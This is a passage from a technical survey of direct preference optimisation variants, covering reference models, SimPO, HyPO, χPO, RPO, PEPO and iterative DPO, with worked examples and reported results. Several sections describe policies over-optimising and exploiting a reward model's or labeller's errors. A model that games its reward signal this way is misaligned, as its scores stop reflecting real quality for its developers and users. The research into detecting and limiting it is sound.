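The reference does not have to be an earlier version of the model being trained. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B using more capable models as references: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which score 20.55 and 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows the best score over several values of β.

| Reference | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
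|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

The stronger of the two references was the worse choice for Mistral-7B. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as its reference, Tulu-2-7B ended up below its starting score, and at β = 0.1 or less it produced degenerate text. In both cases the better reference came from the same family as the model being trained, so Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference helps only if it resembles that model. Four combinations of model and reference are weak evidence for this, and the better reference gave Tulu-2-7B only 0.7 points more than its own reference did. The model and its reference apparently do not need to share a tokeniser. Llama 3 splits text differently from Tulu-2-7B, but the DPO loss needs only the log-probability of each whole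 response.

The best β was 1.0 with a well-matched reference, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model served as its own reference. At β = 1, a pair's weight falls to 0.05 once the policy's margin exceeds the reference's by 3 nats. Training then does little more than bring the policy's margins up to the reference's, which is close to imitation. Mistral-7B's best score, 20.25, was also almost the same as its reference model's. Liu and colleagues report benchmark scores for these runs, but not drift. They propose using KL divergence to judge whether two models are compatible, but warn that estimates of it vary widely from sample to sample.

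### Several references at once

Le, Tran and colleagues, in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, penalise the policy's KL divergence from several references, each with a weight a_k. They considered the exact optimum too hard to derive, so they maximised a lower bound. This leads to the DPO loss with a single combined reference:

π_comb(y|x) = 1 / Σ a_k/π_k(y|x)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest value. If two equally weighted references give a response probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the combined value is about 0.02. The exact solution is simple because a weighted sum of reverse KL penalties equals, apart from a constant, a single penalty relative to the references' weighted geometric mean. The exact loss would therefore use the weighted average of their log-probabilities. In the example, the geometric mean is about 0.07 before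 normalisation.

Under either formula, a response has a high reference probability only if every reference gives it a reasonable probability. But the DPO loss evaluates the combined reference only on the recorded pairs, so this does little to constrain the policy on unseen responses.

Unrelated models can give the same text very different probabilities, which makes training unstable. Le and colleagues therefore clip each additional reference's log-probability to stay close to the first reference's, with a limit of 10% or less. If the first reference gives −40, a 10% limit keeps the others between −44 and −36. On three small datasets, their method ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 6.5 percentage points.

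Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, got the opposite result with seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They devised four new ways to set the weights and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 5,000 pairs at a time. On SafeRLHF, six of the seven references, each used alone in DPO, beat every mixture. On UltraFeedback, only one mixture beat the single references, by a margin that could be chance, and Le and colleagues' original weighting crashed within five batches.

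Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of reference matters little and that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent. This is hard to reconcile with Tulu-2-7B's degenerate outputs, but their experiment could not have detected such outputs because they measured only how well the trained model ranked held-out pairs.

### Training without a reference

SimPO removes the reference altogether. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response, its loss for one pair is

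L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_w|)·log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|)·log π(y_l|x) − γ)

Dividing by length turns each log-probability into an average per token, and γ is the target that β times the difference between the two averages should exceed. Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −40 over 50 tokens and the rejected one −38 over 40 tokens. The rejected response is more probable as a whole, but the chosen one has the higher average, −0.80 against −0.95. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2, values from Pan and colleagues' tuning, the expression inside σ is 2.5·0.15 − 1.2 = −0.83, and the pair's weight is 0.70.

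SimPO has two advantages over DPO. It needs no second model in memory, and it avoids a mismatch between training and generation. DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference, whereas a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities. Yuan, Yu and colleagues cite a finding by Meng, Xia and Chen that, after DPO, the implicit reward and the policy's own likelihood rank two responses in the same order only about half the time.

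Removing the reference also removes a restraint on the policy. It is equivalent to using a uniform reference, which gives every response the same probability, because the margin is then zero on every pair. Liu and colleagues prove that the KL penalty then becomes an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability widely, whether or not the responses are sensible. In the earlier example, where a reward model scored C three points too high, the optimal policy at β = 1 gave C a probability of 0.17. With a uniform reference, that probability rises to 0.91.

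Liu and colleagues tested this plain version, without SimPO's length correction or target, on Mistral-7B. It scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers were more than twice as long. Yet the policy's own probabilities ranked 69.7% of held-out pairs correctly, against 60.5% after DPO. Closing the gap between training and generation therefore does not by itself produce better text.

SimPO itself does better than the plain version. In Yuan, Yu and colleagues' experiments, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings, by 3.3 to 6.4 points after the scores were corrected for length. In Pan and colleagues' table above, it leads on the two Base models and trails slightly on the two Instruct models. Pan and colleagues suspect that length is the reason. The two responses in a pair differed in length by an average of 47% of the longer one in the data for the Base models, compared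 with 30% and 22% in the data for the Instruct models. If they are right, SimPO's advantage comes largely from its own length correction, which a method with a reference could also use.

Defenders of the reference argue that it stabilises training. According to Pan and colleagues, Meng, Xia and Chen themselves acknowledge that SimPO is less robust and more likely to make a model forget earlier abilities. Yuan, Yu and colleagues' results on six tests of knowledge and reasoning mildly support this. DPO averaged higher than SimPO in three of four settings, with its largest lead, 1.9 points, on Llama-3-8B Instruct. Neither group compared SimPO and DPO at equal drift, which would directly test whether the reference restrains the policy usefully.

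### Overriding the reference where it is wrong

Yuan, Yu and colleagues' own method, HyPO, keeps the reference on some pairs and drops it on others. If Δ_θ is the policy's margin and Δ_ref is the reference's, then m = Δ_θ − Δ_ref. When Δ_ref is negative, the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability. The pair's weight then starts to fade once Δ_θ rises above Δ_ref, even if the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

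Take β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_θ = −1. The policy still makes the rejected response e, or about 2.7, times as probable as the chosen one. But the relative margin is 2, so DPO gives the pair a weight of just 0.12. HyPO replaces the reference's margin with zero whenever it is negative:

m_HyPO = Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref)

In the example, this gives −1 − 0 = −1, and the weight rises to 0.73. The table shows the values for the same pair as the policy improves.

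| Policy's margin | DPO weight | Weight just after a hard update | HyPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

If a hard update happens when the policy's margin is −1, the new reference still favours the rejected response, and the weight falls to 0.27 by the time the policy's margin reaches zero. HyPO keeps the weight at ½ or more until that point.

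Yuan, Yu and colleagues measured how often three Llama-3-8B models gave the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one on UltraFeedback's training data. Even a model already trained with SimPO did so on about 45% of pairs. A better reference therefore reduces premature satisfaction, but much of it remains.

The margins behind that share, however, are for whole responses and are not corrected for length. A longer text usually has a lower probability, so the reference may give a rejected response the higher probability merely because it is shorter, as in the pair with 50 and 40 tokens. SimPO trains on the average per token, and its model may rank many of these pairs correctly by that measure. On such pairs, HyPO pushes the policy to make a long answer more probable than a short one, which has no obvious connection with the quality of its answers.

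The clip helps on its own. Yuan, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B Base with DPO and with HyPO, using the same starting point and settings. HyPO's length-controlled score was 28.8, compared with 24.3 for DPO and 26.1 for DPO with an added supervised term. HyPO also won 55.9% of direct comparisons.

Their headline score for this model, 34.7, comes from a version that also uses a SimPO-trained reference and requires the policy's margin to gain an extra 10 nats on every pair. The clip alone produced less than half of the total improvement over DPO. TR-DPO scored 31.8 in the same study, below the full method but above the clip alone, although the runs were not tuned the same way.

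HyPO can also amplify labelling errors. If a label is wrong and the reference correctly favoured the other response, clipping strengthens the push towards the worse response, as Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that HyPO matches or improves on the baselines across tests of general ability, but their GSM8K results contradict this. On Llama-3-8B Instruct, accuracy fell from 74.8% before preference training to 73.5% with DPO, 71.3% with SimPO and 70.3% with HyPO. HyPO also scored lowest of the three on the Base model. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tracked margins on held-out pairs during training but did not measure KL divergence, so it is unknown how far HyPO moves the policy from the reference to reach its higher win rates.

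### A different β for each batch or pair

The remaining option is to keep the reference and vary β. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *β-DPO* that the best β depends on the data. When the two responses in each pair were close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut Pythia-1.4B's win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with much weaker ones from a small model, a higher β helped.

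Their method sets β separately for each batch:

β_batch = β₀·(1 + a·(M − M₀))

M is the batch's average gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected responses, M₀ is a running average of that gap, and a sets the strength of the adjustment. With β₀ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, a batch whose gap is 1 above M₀ gets β = 0.15. The method also leaves out a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with unusual gaps. On Anthropic's dialogues, Pythia 2.8B's win rate was 51.5% with DPO and 57.1% with this method.

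Applying the formula to individual pairs worked badly. On a mixture in which 40% of the pairs had the weaker rejected responses, DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, the batch version 34.9% and the pair-by-pair version 16.8%. Wu and colleagues blame outliers, which receive extreme values of β. Their main experiments compare win rates, not drift.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* presents a pair-by-pair method that does work, ε-DPO. For each pair it estimates whether a slightly different β would separate the two responses better. Training a new model for every candidate β is out of the question, so the method extrapolates. A policy trained at a slightly lower β should lie a little further from the reference, so ε-DPO approximates its token scores as

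(1 + ε)·f_θ − ε·f_ref

where f_θ and f_ref are the scores from the policy and the reference. Moving the scores back towards the reference approximates a higher β. If the pair's margin grows steadily as β falls, the method uses β/(1 + ε) for that pair. If the margin grows steadily as β rises, it uses β/(1 − ε), and otherwise it leaves β alone. The average over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. None of this needs another pass through either model.

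β-DPO raises β where the gap in implicit reward is wide, while ε-DPO tends to raise it where the gap is narrow. For a pair with a relative margin near zero, the gradient's strength is about β/2, so a higher β strengthens the gradient on pairs that the policy barely distinguishes. On Llama-3-8B Instruct, ε-DPO reached a length-controlled score of 46.4, against 43.4 for β-DPO and 40.3 for DPO. The scores for the other methods come from earlier papers, so small differences are unreliable.

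In the ε-DPO experiments, researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's dialogues at four values of β and plotted win rate against drift, measured as KL divergence. Both versions of TR-DPO drifted further than DPO and ε-DPO, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same divergence. This is evidence that moving the reference on a fixed schedule causes more drift than the improvement requires. But it comes from one small model and an automatic judge, and TR-DPO's results depend heavily on the schedule. The plot also cannot show which responses gained probability as the policy drifted.

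## Penalising uncertainty and collecting fresh responses

When a response has never been compared with another, a developer can either treat it as worse than its estimated reward suggests, which is called pessimism, or collect a new comparison. Pessimism needs only the comparisons already recorded. Collecting a new one means sampling responses from the current policy and having a person or a model compare them.

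### Single-policy and all-policy concentrability

The amount of data a method needs depends on coverage, which researchers measure with a concentrability coefficient. Let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the data. For one prompt, the coefficient of a policy π is

κ(π) = Σ π(y)²/μ(y)

This is the average of π(y)/μ(y) over responses sampled from the policy π. It equals 1 when π and μ are the same and becomes large when π favours responses that μ rarely produces. In the table, μ assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to A, B and C.

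| Policy (A, B, C) | κ(π) | KL(π‖μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 9.6 | 0.88 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 100 | 4.6 |

Suppose the goal is to do as well as the policy that always gives A. A method has a single-policy guarantee if the number of pairs it needs grows with that policy's coefficient, which is 1.7. With an all-policy guarantee, the number grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent, which is 100 here, so the same goal takes about 60 times as many pairs.

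DPO has only an all-policy guarantee. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to earlier work, including *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024). *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also states DPO's guarantee in terms of the largest coefficient. The guarantee is limited in this way because DPO treats all its reward estimates as equally reliable. If a few comparisons happen to make C look good, DPO moves probability to C.

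For long texts, a policy that always writes the same response has an enormous coefficient, so even a single-policy guarantee is useless for matching it. The guarantee is more useful for policies that spread their probability over many responses. For example, a policy that draws eight responses from μ and keeps the best is at most eight times as likely as μ to give any response, so its coefficient is at most 8.

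### χ²-regularised preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation is avoidable even when data are missing, and that it happens because existing algorithms make poor use of the data they have. No method can learn how good C is without data on it, but a method can do at least as well as the policies that the data cover well.

Their method, χPO, adds a second penalty to the KL penalty in DPO's objective. This is the χ² divergence (chi-squared), which equals (κ(π) − 1)/2 when the reference policy produced the data. With t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the derivation of DPO then goes through with t + log t in place of log t:

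L_χPO = −log σ(β·(φ(t_w) − φ(t_l))), where φ(t) = t + log t

Here t_w and t_l are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. The full method also clips the expression inside σ to a fixed range. The method needs the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward formula then no longer holds. Any positive weight on the logarithm gives the same guarantee.

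If rewards span a range of R, t can reach about exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone, but adding the extra term limits it to about 1 + R/β. The table shows the probability of C under the optimal policy for the earlier reward model, which scored C three points too high.

| β | KL penalty alone | KL and χ² penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | above 0.99 | 0.27 |

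This caution has a price. If C really were three points better, χPO would be just as slow to use it.

The guarantee applies to every comparison policy π* that the data cover. With J for the average true reward, n for the number of pairs and a suitable β,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ a·√(κ(π*)/n)

where a depends on the range of the rewards and on how many policies the model can represent. The proof starts from the fact that the reward estimate is accurate on average for responses drawn from the reference. If its typical error there is e, its average error on another policy's responses is at most about e·√κ. The χ² penalty grows like β·κ, and e·√κ − β·κ never exceeds e²/(4β), whatever κ is. However far the policy moves, the error it exploits can exceed the penalty it pays only by that amount. The KL divergence is at most log κ, which grows too slowly to give such a limit.

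The factor a increases exponentially with the reward range, so the bound gives little idea of how many pairs a real run needs. The best β also depends on κ(π*), which nobody knows in advance. If β is chosen without knowing it, the bound contains κ(π*) instead of its square root.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference from DPO with four responses. The reference gives a safe response, whose reward is ½, a probability of ½. It gives two rare responses a probability of 1/(2n) each, and the fourth response has the rest. One rare response has a reward of 1, while the other and the fourth response have a reward of 0. With n pairs, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and training may then assign the high reward to the wrong one. For n = 100 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone then gives that response a probability of 0.60 and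 the safe response 0.40. Its average true reward is 0.20, below the reference's 0.255. With both penalties, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.93, and the average true reward is 0.47. DPO can avoid the error with a higher β, but then it stays too close to the reference to gain much.

χPO still computes its loss only on recorded pairs. For the three policies that all had a DPO loss of 0.64, its losses are 0.58, 0.61 and 0.64, so it favours the one that gives C the least probability. But (0.01, 0.001, 0.989) also has a loss of 0.58, although it gives C almost all the probability. The guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the reference produced the data. A reference that gives C a probability of 1/3 would almost certainly produce it at least once in ten pairs. A response missing from a large dataset must therefore be rare under the reference, and the limit on t keeps it fairly rare.

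Huang, Zhan and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the win rates are averages over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

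The two methods' best results differ by less than the measurement error. A poor choice of β or too many epochs harms χPO much less, though its results also declined after four epochs at β = 0.05. At the same β, χPO's policies stayed much closer to the reference, so the table doesn't compare quality at the same distance from the reference.

### DPO with a supervised loss

A simpler way to add pessimism is to keep rewarding the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) call this Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, and derive it by imagining an opponent. For any policy, the opponent picks a reward function that fits the preference labels reasonably well but rates the policy as low as possible compared with a baseline. Training looks for the policy that does best against this opponent. A policy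 that relies on C does badly, because the opponent can lower C's reward without fitting the labels any worse.

Under certain conditions, this search reduces to a single loss. With the chosen responses as the baseline, the loss for one pair is

L_RPO = L_DPO − η·β·log π(y_w|x)

where η sets the strength of the supervised term. For (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.003, 0.001, 0.996), −log π(A) is 0.51, 1.20 and 5.81, so the added term strongly favours the first policy. Liu, Lu and colleagues point out that β changes only the size of each pair's gradient, whereas the supervised term changes its direction. The supervised push also keeps its strength as the pair's weight fades.

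RPO has a single-policy guarantee, but its proof requires the class of reward functions to be convex, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. This holds for linear models but not in general for the functions a neural network can represent. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without this condition. In their four-response problem, only two policies are available, and each favours one of the rare responses. The supervised term has the same value for both, so it can't help choose between them. The problem is artificial, and far more policies are available when training a real language model.

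Liu, Lu and colleagues tested RPO on two 7-billion-parameter chat models. Chosen responses stayed more probable under RPO than under DPO. With GPT-4 as judge, RPO beat DPO in 56% and 54% of 150 comparisons, differences that could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rates rose slightly, from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

### PEPO's ensemble of adapters

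χPO needs the reference to match the distribution that produced the data, and RPO needs a baseline that the data cover. UltraFeedback's responses came from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. Barla and colleagues designed Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO) for this situation. It estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several models:

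1. Split the preference pairs into L subsets that don't overlap.
2. Train a separate low-rank adapter on each subset, using a DPO loss with a small constant added inside σ so that each pair demands a slightly smaller margin.
3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the L models assigns to it, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

The full method also corrects each model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the prompt. Ignoring that correction, suppose one model gives (A, B, C) probabilities of (0.55, 0.05, 0.40) and another gives (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). The minima are 0.55, 0.05 and 0.05, which rescale to about (0.85, 0.08, 0.08). C ends up with a low probability, despite the first model's 0.40, because the second model gave it only 0.05.

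Rejection sampling avoids the sum over every possible text that rescaling would require. It draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's probability for the response. When drawing from the first model, it always accepts A or B, and accepts C with probability 0.05/0.40, or one in eight. It accepts 65% of proposals in this example, but the rate falls as the models diverge.

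PEPO's single-policy guarantee measures coverage against the distribution that produced the data, without needing to know that distribution. The theorem covers only the tabular case, in which every prompt and response has its own free parameter. The number of pairs it requires grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible responses, which makes it far too large for text. The theorem also requires at least 3.5·log(X·Y²/δ) models, for X prompts, Y responses and a failure probability of δ. Even one prompt with three responses needs 19 models at δ = 0.05, but the experiments used between two and four. They took the minimum token by token, because rejection sampling was too slow for large tests.

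In the UltraFeedback experiments where DPO over-optimised, PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off. PEPO used two members for the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr and Mistral models and three for Llama-3.1-8B. It also improved on DPO for Yi-34B. The table shows win rates against the initial model at each method's best epoch, with Llama-3-70B as judge.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
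|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The flat curves are weaker evidence than they seem. With three members, each adapter trains on a third of the pairs and takes a third as many steps per epoch as the DPO model, so some of the decline may only be delayed. The comparison at the best epoch avoids this problem. Larger ensembles did worse on Zephyr and Mistral because each member had too little data.

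Disagreement between the adapters also reveals only the errors they don't share. They all start from the same model and learn from the same kind of labels, so they may all come to prefer long answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to ensembles of reward models, which can make the same mistakes on unfamiliar responses.

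### Pessimism with a moving reference

Updating the reference undermines χPO's protection, because t measures coverage only if the reference produced the data. A hard update resets t to 1 for every response, including one that the policy has made 30 times more likely and that nobody has compared with another.

With β = 1 and the reward model that overrates C, the combined penalty keeps C's probability at 0.03 if the reference is frozen. If each round instead trains the policy to its optimum and uses it as the next reference, C's probability is 0.03, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.51 after the first four rounds. The penalty limits each round's increase relative to that round's starting policy, and the increases multiply across rounds.

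Barla and colleagues created a similar mismatch with three actions. The best action had a probability of 0.93 in the data but only 0.00025 under the reference, which put nearly all its probability on a worse action. χPO failed because it treated the best action as uncertain, although the data covered it well. A reference that has drifted could cause the same error, and also the opposite error of treating an untested response as safe. On UltraFeedback the assumption fails even before the first update, and updating the reference would normally increase the mismatch as the policy moves away from the recorded responses.

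RPO's supervised term doesn't involve the reference, so a developer could add it to TR-DPO unchanged, and it would keep the policy close to the chosen responses while the reference moved. PEPO is harder to combine with a moving reference. It produces a rule for combining several models, which can't serve directly as the next reference because computing its exact probability for a whole response is intractable. Barla and colleagues recommend using PEPO only as the last step of training.

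### What fresh responses add

If the data compare only A with B, no schedule for updating the reference can reveal whether C is better than A, but labelling new samples from the policy can. When the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of two samples is C, and a label on such a pair directly tests the policy's shift towards C.

Under (0.003, 0.001, 0.996), however, the chance is only 0.8%, because both samples are nearly always C. So fresh comparisons are most useful while the policy still produces the alternatives.

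*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured the benefit on four datasets of summaries and dialogues. Both offline and online training used the IPO loss. The offline runs drew pairs from the fixed dataset, while the online runs sampled pairs from the current policy and used a preference model to label them. A separate "gold" preference model judged the results.

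At equal KL divergence from the initial model, online training generally had higher win rates than offline training, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summarisation and for helpfulness in dialogue. Both kinds of training eventually over-optimised. The comparison favoured offline training in one respect, because the researchers pooled results from many offline configurations but used only one online configuration. They didn't equalise the compute used.

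The online labeller was trained on the same preference pairs as the offline runs, so the online runs used no additional human judgements. Their advantage must come from labelling the responses the policy was producing during training. Tang and colleagues tested whether wider coverage or better responses in the data could explain the gap between online and offline training, and found neither explanation convincing. Larger models didn't close the gap either. Offline training did improve when its data was sampled from a distribution close to the starting policy. This complicates the theory, in which coverage determines how much data DPO needs. Comparisons between responses the policy is currently likely to write may matter more than having varied responses somewhere in the dataset.

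Tang and colleagues also found that offline training produced policies better at ranking pairs but worse at writing responses. Their models were not state of the art even in 2024, so the size of the gap may be different today.

### Iterative DPO and merging along the path

Iterative DPO is a compromise between offline and fully online training. In each round, the current policy generates responses, a labeller turns them into preference pairs, and DPO trains on those pairs with the current policy as the reference. The reference at the start of each round is therefore the same policy that generated the data. χPO requires this match, and TR-DPO does not preserve it.

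*TPMM-DPO* reports recent results from three such rounds with Llama-3.2-3B on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. The first round used recorded pairs. In later rounds, UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, scored the policy's own responses. To simulate noisy labels, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a randomly chosen share of the pairs.

The remedy they propose, also called TPMM-DPO, replaces the latest policy as reference with a weighted average of the weights of all the models so far:

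θ_ref = Σ α_i·θ_i

Here θ_0 is the initial model and θ_i is the policy after round i. The weights α_i are positive and sum to one. They are learned from preference pairs, with a bonus for spreading weight across several models. Without this bonus, nearly all the weight went to one model and the final win rate was 63.0% instead of 68.4%.

The table shows win rates against the initial model, with GPT-4.1-nano as judge.

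| Labels swapped | Reference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Latest policy | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 0% | Merged | 58.2% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | Latest policy | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 10% | Merged | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | Latest policy | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 30% | Merged | 53.0% | 57.4% | 58.9% |

With clean labels, ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round, so moving the reference and data together did not itself cause a decline. With 10% of labels swapped, the win rate fell by 1.8 points in the third round, which is within the error for 1,000 prompts. On prompts from UltraFeedback, however, it fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

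Merging helped even with clean labels, so it does more than limit the damage from noise. This may be because the average can keep some of the initial model, whose share of the reference shrinks quickly under TR-DPO's soft update. The learned weights also contributed, since an equal average of all the models reached only 63.7% in the third round with 10% noise. When half the labels were swapped, they carried no information, and neither reference helped.

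The experiment also included sDPO, which splits a fixed dataset into parts and uses the policy trained on each part as the reference for the next. This resembles TR-DPO with hard updates. At 10% noise, sDPO reached 61.8%, about the same as the best round of iterative DPO, but it was 2 points lower on the UltraFeedback prompts. In this small test, fresh responses had no clear advantage over a moving reference on fixed data.

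### Nash-based methods

All the methods so far assume that each response has a single hidden reward, but human preferences can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time, no set of rewards fits. Nash-based methods instead look for the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. In this example, a policy that always gives A wins only 20% of the time against one that always gives C, while a policy that picks among the three at random wins 50% of the time against any opponent.

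Such methods usually train by self-play. In each round, a response's reward is its chance of beating a response from the current policy, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. The opponent therefore changes as the policy is updated.

Circular preferences make coverage harder to achieve, because a response missing from the data might beat policy A even when the data cover A well. With a single reward, good data on A are enough to guarantee doing about as well as A. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have such a single-policy guarantee when preferences may be circular. They construct two problems that differ only in their true preferences, and every algorithm falls short by a fixed amount on at least one of them, however many preference pairs it has.

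The χPO paper's self-play method, an iterative version of χPO, needs the data to cover, for any policy, an opponent that does nearly as well as possible against it. The method learns a preference model from the recorded pairs, then uses that model to judge responses. Each round penalises the new policy's distance from both the initial reference and the current policy, so the initial reference remains a fixed anchor while the opponent changes. The method has a theoretical guarantee, but the paper's experiments test only ordinary χPO.

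### Costs and errors in the labeller

χPO and RPO cost almost nothing extra, since they reuse log-probabilities that DPO already computes. PEPO's total training cost is also close to DPO's. For the 8-billion-parameter model, an epoch took 3.61 hours on one GPU with a single adapter and 0.90 hours on four GPUs with four.

PEPO's extra computation comes when it generates text, and it recurs with every response because every member has to run at each token. Answering and scoring AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts took about 1.25 hours on one A100 GPU with the token-by-token method. With rejection sampling it took about 80 hours, because the procedure kept rejecting proposals until it reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer.

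Iterative DPO doesn't make the final model slower to use, but each round needs new responses and labels. Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, so developers often use a reward model or a language model as the labeller. The policy can then exploit the labeller's errors, a problem Gao and colleagues measured in RLHF.

Dai and colleagues show how a labeller's accuracy can fall during training. They collected responses from RLHF runs and called a response unsupported if it contained a token that would not occur at that point in the reward model's training data. They paired each response with one from the initial model and used a stronger reward model to determine which was better. The original reward model picked the better response in 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Unsupported responses became more common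 as training went on.

At 58.1% accuracy, about 42% of labels are wrong. In the TPMM-DPO experiment, randomly swapping 30% of labels removed most of the gain from iterative DPO. A labeller's errors can do more harm than random errors because they follow patterns that the policy can learn to produce.

Pessimism can limit this risk too. Dai and colleagues' method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the estimates for supported ones unchanged, so the policy learns to stay where the reward model is more accurate. They report less over-optimisation with this method than with the others they compared.

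The labeller should also not be the only judge of the result. In the TPMM-DPO experiment, UltraRM both labelled the new pairs and provided one of the reported scores, so a policy that exploited UltraRM's errors would have done well on that score. The win rates from GPT-4.1-nano are better evidence because that model was not used for labelling.
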